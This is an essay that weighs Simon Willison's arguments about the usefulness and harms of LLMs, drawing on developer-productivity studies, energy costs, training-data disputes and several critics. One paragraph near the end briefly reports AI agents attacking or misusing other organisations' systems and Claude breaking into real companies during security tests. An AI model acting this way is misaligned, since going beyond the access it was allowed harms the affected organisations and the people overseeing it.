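Glyph is more convincing about why people misjudge these numbers. He compares prompting to a slot machine. Users remember a ten-minute prompt that saved four hours of work, but may not notice that they spent six hours on prompts that failed. Some of the checking also falls on other people. If a junior developer believes a wrong answer and builds on it, a senior colleague has to fix the result, and the junior's estimate of the time saved won't include the time the colleague spent.

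Cory Doctorow, who recommended Glyph's essay on his blog Pluralistic, argued that users disagree so sharply about LLMs because only some of them can choose when to use one. Others have a boss who fired their colleagues and ordered them to supervise a model doing the colleagues' work. Willison can choose, so his experience is a poor guide to how the tools affect people who can't.

### Willison's appeal to experience

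His experience nonetheless carries much of his argument. On the podcast, Donnell complained about people who said that LLMs were just like crypto. Crypto had been around for 15 years, Donnell said, and had proved useful only for scams and for buying heroin online, whereas programmers were already getting value from LLMs. Willison agreed. He added that Bitcoin miners burn electricity merely to outdo one another, while a company trains a model once and millions of people can then use it. (This leaves out the electricity needed to answer their questions.)

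Willison then said that anyone "still denying its utility" was engaged in "motivated reasoning". He thought it was fair to find LLMs creepy or to worry about jobs, but that neither concern made the tools useless. He also rejected the argument that everyone who finds them useful is "just deluding themselves".

Willison's charge of motivated reasoning is weak. A critic who dislikes LLMs may still be right about them, and someone who has spent years explaining LLMs has motives too. In the same interview, Willison said it is very easy to convince yourself that ChatGPT is useless, because it makes stupid mistakes in arithmetic and logic puzzles. Some of the people he was accusing had presumably tested it on such problems.

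The point about delusion is stronger, but it depends on what people say they have gained. A programmer who gets a working program is unlikely to be wrong about having it. People are worse at judging how much time a tool saved them, because they never see how long the task would have taken without it. Willison's own estimate in 2023 was modest. He thought LLMs made him two to five times as fast at typing code, which was only 10% of his work, so the saving came to 5% to 8% of his working time.

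### Faster, or only feeling faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether developers can judge their own speed. They ran the trial for METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, but afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

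Skilled users can therefore be wrong about whether AI saves them time. This seriously weakens arguments that rely on a person's own sense of speed, as Willison's did. The trial doesn't show that the tools were useless, since some developers said working with AI took less effort.

The setting also favored working by hand. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. In the formula, *H* was low because they knew the code so well, and *P* was low because the AI lacked that knowledge. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

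METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero (the first ran from 38% less time to 9% more). METR considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the effect, and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even on half their tasks, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

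People's impressions are hard to rely on. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI had tripled their speed. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

Records of finished work avoid this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. Output meant the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. The company came close to its target after ten months. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting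 their work into smaller pieces.

There was hardly any gain in old codebases, which fits the slowdown in METR's first trial. The developers chose when to start using AI, so part of the increase may have other causes. But the increase is too large and too closely tied to AI use for delusion to be a good explanation.

Reviewers also had more to check, with each handling about twice as many pull requests. People increasingly approved them without comment, and automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes. This suggests that quality did not decline, although reversals and fixes only reflect errors that somebody noticed.

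More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They found that with the most autonomous coding agents, saved changes rose by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total use didn't increase.

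Their explanation is that people still have to do other parts of the job, where AI is a poor substitute for them. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra work by AI is worthless without extra work by people. A 30% rise in releases is a real gain, but far smaller than a programmer would guess from watching an agent write code.

### What changed in November 2025

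Willison now says that coding agents became reliable only recently. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A year later, on November 24, 2026, Willison (2026) wrote in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that it was the first model with which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, generally did the right thing by default. Before its release, he hadn't used Claude Code every day, because he had to correct it so often that it didn't feel like "a clear accelerant". OpenAI's models from November 2025 had a similar effect on its own agent, Codex.

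This concession fits the results of METR's first trial, in which developers mostly used Anthropic's earlier models. It doesn't contradict what Willison said in 2023, when he was mostly talking about smaller pieces of code. He is presumably not just defending whatever is new, since he admits that a tool he writes about constantly wasn't clearly saving him time.

A better model can make a task worth delegating even if checking gets no faster. In the example with 40 minutes of checking, raising the success rate from 50% to 90% cuts the expected time from 75 minutes to 51, less than the 60 minutes the task takes by hand. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) attributes the improvement to training in which a program checks the model's answers. Code suits both this training and Willison's argument because a computer can run it to test whether it works.

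Other programmers noticed the change, and Willison collected their accounts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Max Woolf, who had been skeptical of the agents, used them to start rebuilding scikit-learn, a large machine-learning library, in another programming language. The writer Paul Ford, who used to run a software firm, redid his personal website and realized he would have paid someone $25,000 to do it. These are personal impressions, like the ones that misled the developers in METR's study. But Woolf can test whether his library gives correct answers, which is easier than judging whether a two-hour task would have taken three hours without AI.

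Willison dates a second jump to the summer of 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. He says models of this class can solve a problem by brute force if someone gives them a goal and the right tools. He recently gave two of them access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimeters. In the fall, models became good at 3D graphics and games. He told Claude Opus 5.5 that a strategy game it was building wasn't fun enough. The model playtested and rebalanced the game for 12 hours, after which he found it "deeply entertaining". He could easily check both results by looking for the beeping object and playing the game.

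Better agents may also tempt people to check less. Vibe coding usually means accepting a model's code without reading it, while Willison uses "agentic engineering" for more careful professional work with agents. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (May 2026) said it was "disturbing" to realize that the two were converging. He has reason to worry, because his defense of unreliable tools assumes that somebody checks the output.

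### Projects that nobody needed

Willison's own results gave him another doubt. Over the 2025 holidays he used agents to start what he later called "wildly ambitious projects", including a version of the programming language JavaScript that runs inside another language, Python. In his May 2026 talk he said that nobody needed a "buggy, slow, insecure half-baked" JavaScript. He has quietly retired quite a few of the other projects.

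On May 31, Willison discussed a post by David Wilson, who had listed more than 16 projects he had made with AI, most of them by accident. Wilson would ask for a quick script and an hour later have something much bigger that usually didn't solve his original problem. Willison (2026), in *The solution might be cancelling my AI subscription*, found this "very relatable". An agent could take him from a vague idea to a tested and documented program in under an hour, but he could maintain only so many programs. If he abandoned them at once, he asked, "what value was there from creating them in the first place?" Wilson saw no solution except using AI less, while Willison hoped people could learn discipline.

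The earlier calculations assume that the person would otherwise have done the task by hand. But in April 2023 Willison said he wouldn't have bothered with his four examples, so the model didn't save him the hours they would have taken. The right comparison is between the time he spent and what the results were worth to him. Suppose a small program is worth 20 minutes of someone's time, and a model produces a working one in 70% of attempts. An attempt is then worth 14 minutes on average, so if prompting and checking take 15, the person loses a minute, even if the program would have taken an hour to write by hand. Ford's $25,000 figure has the same weakness, since he hadn't paid anyone to do the work.

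Some people do get lasting value from such projects. Willison quoted several commenters with ADHD who said that agents helped them concentrate. One said they were finishing side projects for the first time because the projects now worked before boredom set in.

Programs that people rely on also need upkeep. In November 2026 Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used data transfer program. Agents had converted curl's 185,000 lines of code into 340,000 lines of Rust, another programming language, in a little over three weeks. Stenberg's team fixed just over 200 bugs in the original during that time. None of the Rust versions had those fixes, and he asked whether they would keep up.

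Willison's recent work on his own software is better evidence of usefulness than his holiday experiments, because it included fixes he had a use for before a model could write them. In the three weeks before his November post, he put out eight releases of Datasette and llm, which he has maintained for years. He credits Claude Fable 5.2 with getting him through problems he had been putting off for several years.

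## Harms, and which criticisms Willison thinks should be pressed

Willison's gains from LLMs don't show that everyone else comes out ahead, because other people may pay for them in electricity, lost income or junk text. Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, discussed this on December 31 under the heading "LLMs need better criticism". On some of the sites he visits, he wrote, merely suggesting that LLMs are useful could start a huge fight. His argument has four premises:

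1. LLMs do serious harm. He lists the environmental impact, the ethics of the training data, unreliability, "negative applications" and the possible effect on jobs.
2. Hype is leading people to make bad decisions about LLMs, and they need accurate advice to make better ones.
3. Experienced users know that LLMs have good applications.
4. A critic who calls LLMs useless loses the trust of those users, even when the critic is right about the harms.

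Willison concluded that critics should admit the good uses of language models and press the harms. The fourth premise of his argument is a warning from Danilo Campos, which Willison had quoted a year earlier. Campos also thought that "lazy" critiques damaged the credibility of AI criticism in general.

Willison asks for more than Campos did. He wrote that telling people the field is "environmentally catastrophic plagiarism machines that constantly make things up" does them a disservice, "no matter how much truth that represents". But someone could say all that and still find LLMs useful. Willison objects that such critics leave out the uses. That is a fair objection to advice for a company choosing its software, but expecting a reporter investigating a data center's power supply to cover the uses seems too much to ask.

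### Cheaper prompts and more data centers

In his review, Willison follows a section titled "The environmental impact got better" with one titled "The environmental impact got much, much worse".

Willison took the low price of prompts as a sign that they use little energy, because he had heard "on good authority" that Google wasn't selling them at a loss. In December 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4. A year later it charged $2.50 for GPT-4o and 15 cents for GPT-4o mini. Willison calculated that Google's cheapest model could describe all 68,000 pictures in his photo library for $1.68.

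That inference is reasonable, because if Google covers its costs, it can't spend more than $1.68 on electricity for the job. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy about 17 kilowatt-hours, or a quarter of a watt-hour per photo, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for 90 seconds. The real figure must be lower, because the price also has to cover chips and staff. Willison concluded that people needn't feel guilty about the vast majority of their prompts.

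His second section describes how Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were spending billions on data centers, with a "very material impact" on the electricity grid. He compared this to the railway booms of the 1800s, when rival companies built lines along the same routes. Those booms left behind useful infrastructure and many bankruptcies. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for under $6 million, which made him wonder whether all the new data centers were necessary.

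In his next annual review, Willison (2025) connected the two trends. AI companies kept reducing the energy needed per token, but people responded by using far more tokens, especially for coding agents. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Willison was himself planning to move to a $200-a-month subscription.

Both trends continued in 2026. As Piper noted, answers of GPT-4's quality are now about a thousand times cheaper, but Anthropic's coding agent costs an average of $6 a day per engineer, over three times what Willison's whole photo library would have cost. A price that high no longer offers much reassurance about energy use, because six dollars would buy 60 kilowatt-hours, about what an American home uses in two days. The agent surely uses much less, but you can't tell that from its price. Willison's advice about guilt therefore holds for a question typed into a chatbot, but may not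 for an agent that works all day.

He also thinks critics focus on the wrong environmental problem. The writer Andy Masley convinced him that worries about data centers' water use are mostly overblown, and Willison objects to them mainly because they distract from energy consumption, carbon emissions and noise. This is an example of his argument for better criticism, since a resident who wrongly complains about water will find it harder to get people to listen about noise.

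### Training data and lost income

On training data, Willison has quoted Jens Ohlig's suggestion that the industry's "intellectual property problems" should have been called "Grand Theft Autocomplete". In July 2026 Willison quoted a more detailed complaint from Josh Comeau, who sells programming courses. Comeau's new course was on track to sell about a third as many copies as usual, and other course creators told him their revenue had fallen by half or more. He suspected that AI was the biggest of several causes, because some people doubted that programming jobs would last and others could get personal tutoring from LLMs, which had absorbed the creators' work "without consent or compensation".

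If Comeau is right, he is losing money partly because LLMs are good tutors. Calling them useless would undermine his complaint.

Other programmers are happy that LLMs learned from their code. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, wrote in January 2026 that he felt "great" about it because he had always wanted to make software more widely available. But he had chosen to give his code away, and he can't consent for someone who sells lessons.

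AI can also help people get around open-source licenses. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who maintains the Python library chardet, used Claude to rewrite it and released the result under a more permissive license. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that the old license forbade this. Blanchard replied that a plagiarism detector had found at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the previous one, compared with 80% to 93% between some earlier versions. Willison leaned toward Blanchard's side but called both sides' arguments "entirely credible". He noted that Claude had very likely been trained on chardet, so starting in an empty folder didn't guarantee an independent rewrite.

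Companies that collect training data can also cause problems for people who never use an LLM. In September 2026 Willison linked to a report by Konstantin Ryabitsev about the website that hosts the code of the Linux operating system. The site's servers use 14 processor cores solely to display code changes to automated scrapers, which takes more computing time than all legitimate visits. Willison worries about the same thing happening to sites that run Datasette.

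AI also makes some jobs worse without eliminating them. In June 2024 Willison quoted Catrina Cowart on the work of making AI-written copy sound human. Her employer may have saved money on the first draft, but she had to fact-check throwaway lines as well as the main claims. She described the job as "tedious, horrible work" for next to no pay.

### Slop and the reader's time

In May 2024 Willison helped popularize the word "slop", which he defines as AI-generated content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". By his definition, a bad chatbot summary is not slop if someone asked for it. Merriam-Webster, which made "slop" its 2025 word of the year, defines it by low quality instead.

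In August 2023, Willison gave a talk to WordPress users called *Making Large Language Models work for you* (Willison, 2023). According to Nielsen's notes of the same title (Nielsen, 2023), Willison won't publish anything that takes someone longer to read than it took him to write, and he never commits code that he couldn't understand and explain line by line. He seems to have relaxed the rule about code for small projects, since he built most of the 110 little web tools he made in 2025 by vibe coding.

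Taken literally, the publishing rule is lenient. Someone who spends ten minutes on an article that takes five minutes to read passes, even though a thousand readers will spend 83 hours on it in total. The rule works better as a test of whether the writer has read the text, since carefully reviewing an article before publishing it always takes long enough to pass, and pasting in a chatbot's answer unread usually doesn't.

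In March 2026 Willison (2026) quoted a social media user's similar definition of slop as something that "takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce". He applies the same principle to programming in his guide to working with coding agents. He tells people not to submit code they haven't reviewed, because doing so hands the real work to colleagues who "could have prompted an agent themselves". He also asks for evidence that they checked the code, such as notes on manual tests or a video of the feature working.

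He is less worried about slop on the internet at large. In 2025 he wrote that the web had always been full of junk and that readers would have to find the good material, as before. He admitted that he doesn't use Facebook and might be "innocently unaware" of a tidal wave of it. But the database tester Kyle Kingsbury, whom Willison quoted in November 2026, said that engineers used to judge new software partly by signs of care such as thorough documentation, and that LLMs make these easier to fake. If so, finding the good material will take longer than it used to.

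### The duty to teach

Willison ends his section on criticism by saying that people who understand LLMs "have a duty to help everyone else figure it out". He calls the models "chainsaws disguised as kitchen knives", because typing a question looks easy and the pitfalls are hard to see.

In 2023 an Iowa school district asked ChatGPT which library books described sex acts, because state law required it to remove them. Willison explained that frequent users would spot the problem at once, since the model could hardly answer usefully about a book if it had never seen the full text. In October 2025 he quoted Riana Pfefferkorn's finding that most American cases involving AI-invented material in court filings came from people representing themselves. Many of them presumably couldn't afford a lawyer.

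These cases support the duty to teach, but give mixed support to the idea that critics should acknowledge the uses. The Iowa officials would have done less damage if they had believed ChatGPT was useless. But a person without a lawyer who has seen a chatbot write a decent letter to a landlord won't believe it is useless, though they might listen to a warning to look up every case it cites.

### Ptacek and his critics

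Willison admired the tone of Thomas Ptacek's *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* (2025), but the essay is a poor model of the criticism Willison had asked for. Ptacek confines his case to programming and says he is inclined to believe the skeptics in art, music and writing. He admits that LLMs might displace many developers and that "things could get a lot worse for us", but argues that programmers have always automated other people's jobs and can't expect an exemption. He tells developers who worry about plagiarism to drop the subject because, he says, no profession has shown more contempt for intellectual property.

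Willison quoted the passage on jobs, which links to one of his old comments. He later added Ptacek's explanation that the essay was meant less to persuade than to disrupt an "unproductive equilibrium of uninformed arguments".

Nikhil Suresh, a software consultant, replied within days in *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, on his blog Ludicity. He argued that developers' fondness for piracy doesn't make it acceptable for huge companies to take wealth from working people. He is right. Ptacek shows that some developers are hypocrites, but their objection can still be correct, and plenty of developers have never pirated anything.

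Suresh had already made the concession Willison wants. After watching videos of people programming with AI, he said it looked useful for a fair number of tedious problems. He complained that Ptacek had criticized the wrong people. The most extreme AI haters, he argued, post on Mastodon, a social network that most executives have never heard of, whereas AI enthusiasts influence how companies spend their money. Suresh wrote that an Australian hospital had been so busy with AI projects that it left errors in its data, undercounted COVID deaths and stopped requiring masks too early. He didn't name the hospital or give a source, so this is weak evidence that hype caused any deaths. His point about who influences executives is stronger, and Willison's second premise depends on critics being able to reach people with that kind of power.

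Willison evidently likes this sort of criticism. In July 2026 he recommended a later essay by Suresh, which described an executive who had just written an AI-centered strategy for an organization with over $2 billion in revenue and then admitted to never having used an AI tool. Suresh also described software vendors whose executives wouldn't question customers' claims of hundredfold productivity gains because they might lose a contract. Better explanations of LLMs might help the first executive, but they wouldn't help the vendors, who already knew the claims were absurd.

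In a 2025 post, *I Think I’m Done Thinking About genAI For Now*, the programmer Glyph attacked the whole genre of essays about bad AI criticism. He accused these "anti-antis" of inventing weak opponents and ignoring serious objections such as climate impact and disinformation. He didn't name or link to any of them, so the charge is hard to check. It fits Ptacek's essay, which never mentions the climate, but not Willison's 2024 review, which lists the environment first among the harms.

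Glyph admitted that he had little experience with the tools and couldn't refute people who found them useful. He then imagined a coding agent that was trained on ethically obtained data, used little energy, wasn't forced on anyone by a boss, and was much faster than writing code by hand. He still wouldn't use it. He enjoys reviewing people's code because they learn from his comments, and he found the idea of correcting an agent that never learns "nauseating".

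That is a good reason for Glyph not to use an agent, though it gives other people no reason to stop. He also argues, more broadly, that repetitive code eventually annoys a team into fixing whatever makes it necessary. If an LLM writes that code painlessly, the team may never fix the cause. The harm would come from the tool working, so a critic who insisted that LLMs were useless couldn't make this argument.

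### Knowing that a tool works and refusing it

The argument that language models are useful can also become a way to dismiss moral objections. In January, Willison (2026) recommended Sanfilippo's essay *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype* in a post of the same name. Willison wrote that much of the anti-AI feeling among developers was "justified", but that anyone who let others convince them AI wasn't useful to programmers was taking a real risk with their career.

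This is a warning against a factual mistake. Two days later Mike McQuaid, another programmer, extended it to ethical objections. McQuaid (2026) recommended the same essay and said that people who thought the tools "useless", or who thought "these tools are unethical so I won't use them", had not understood how things had changed. But the second group may understand that the tools are useful and still refuse to use them on ethical grounds.

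Sanfilippo has a better argument against refusal. In a passage that Conffab's *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype* (2026) reprinted, he told programmers that they couldn't control what was happening by refusing to take part. One programmer's refusal will have almost no effect on OpenAI, but people also refuse because they don't want to be complicit, and groups that refuse together, such as unions, sometimes get results.

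Willison hopes that people will learn to use LLMs so that the good applications "outweigh the negative". Weighing good against bad makes sense for harms like electricity use, where society can compare the total harm with the total benefit and tax the electricity if the harm is too great. It works less well for Comeau's complaint. Suppose a million learners each gain $10 worth of tutoring and a thousand teachers each lose $5,000. The net gain is $5 million, but the teachers can still object that nobody asked or paid them. A company could answer that objection by paying them, but not by pointing to the learners' gains.

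### Does admitting the uses help the critics?

None of these writers offers evidence that critics persuade more people by conceding that LLMs have uses. Campos's premise is plausible for an audience that already uses LLMs, and a critic loses little by telling them something they already believe. The concession is riskier with people who haven't tried the tools, since some of them will then try them. Praise from an independent programmer may well increase adoption more than an advertisement would.

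Critics also have a reason to deny the benefits. In November 2026, Willison posted a quotation from the journalist Nilay Patel, who said on a podcast that people couldn't be expected to put up with "the whine of a data center in their backyard" in return for AI search summaries and fake videos. Patel added that "the benefits are not real" and that "agents aren't real". If there were no benefits, he would hardly need to measure the harm, because any harm would be too much. A critic who grants the benefits has to show that the harms are greater, or that they wrong someone in a way that benefits to others can't excuse.

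That is harder to argue, but it is more likely to convince people who have used the tools. A programmer who used a coding agent that morning will reject Patel's claim about agents and may then ignore what he says about data centers, even though the noise is just as loud for the people who live nearby. So Campos is right about "useless", but critics don't all have to mention the uses, as long as they don't deny them.

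### The charge that Willison is a promoter

Willison criticized AI labs in his posts from 2026, contrary to some readers' complaint that he promotes AI companies and mostly criticizes people who misuse the models rather than the models or their makers. He covered several incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked or misused other organizations' systems. When Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real companies during security tests, he called such tests "a spectacularly risky business" and said every AI lab needed to pay attention. He also criticized the British government's AI Security Institute for running similar tests without isolating the agents from the internet.

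Willison has ties to the industry, which he sets out in *About me*. He says he has taken money from an LLM vendor only once, when OpenAI paid him for his time trying GPT-5 before its release and appearing in a promotional video. Vendors often give him early access and free credits, sometimes under confidentiality agreements. In 2025 he also disclosed that Microsoft had paid for a flight, a hotel and some dinners, and that Nvidia had sent him a computer to review. In February 2026 he began selling weekly sponsorships on his blog, and one of the first went to a company advertising tools for running AI. He says sponsors have no influence over what he writes.

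The money is unlikely to explain his opinion, because he was already calling LLMs useful in 2023, two years before OpenAI paid him. Early access is harder to dismiss as an influence, because companies choose whom to invite, and a writer who gets to try new models first has some reason to stay on good terms with those companies, even if nobody asks for a favorable review. Willison (2025) acknowledged that financial interests could influence his writing and said this was why he published the list, an idea he took from Molly White.
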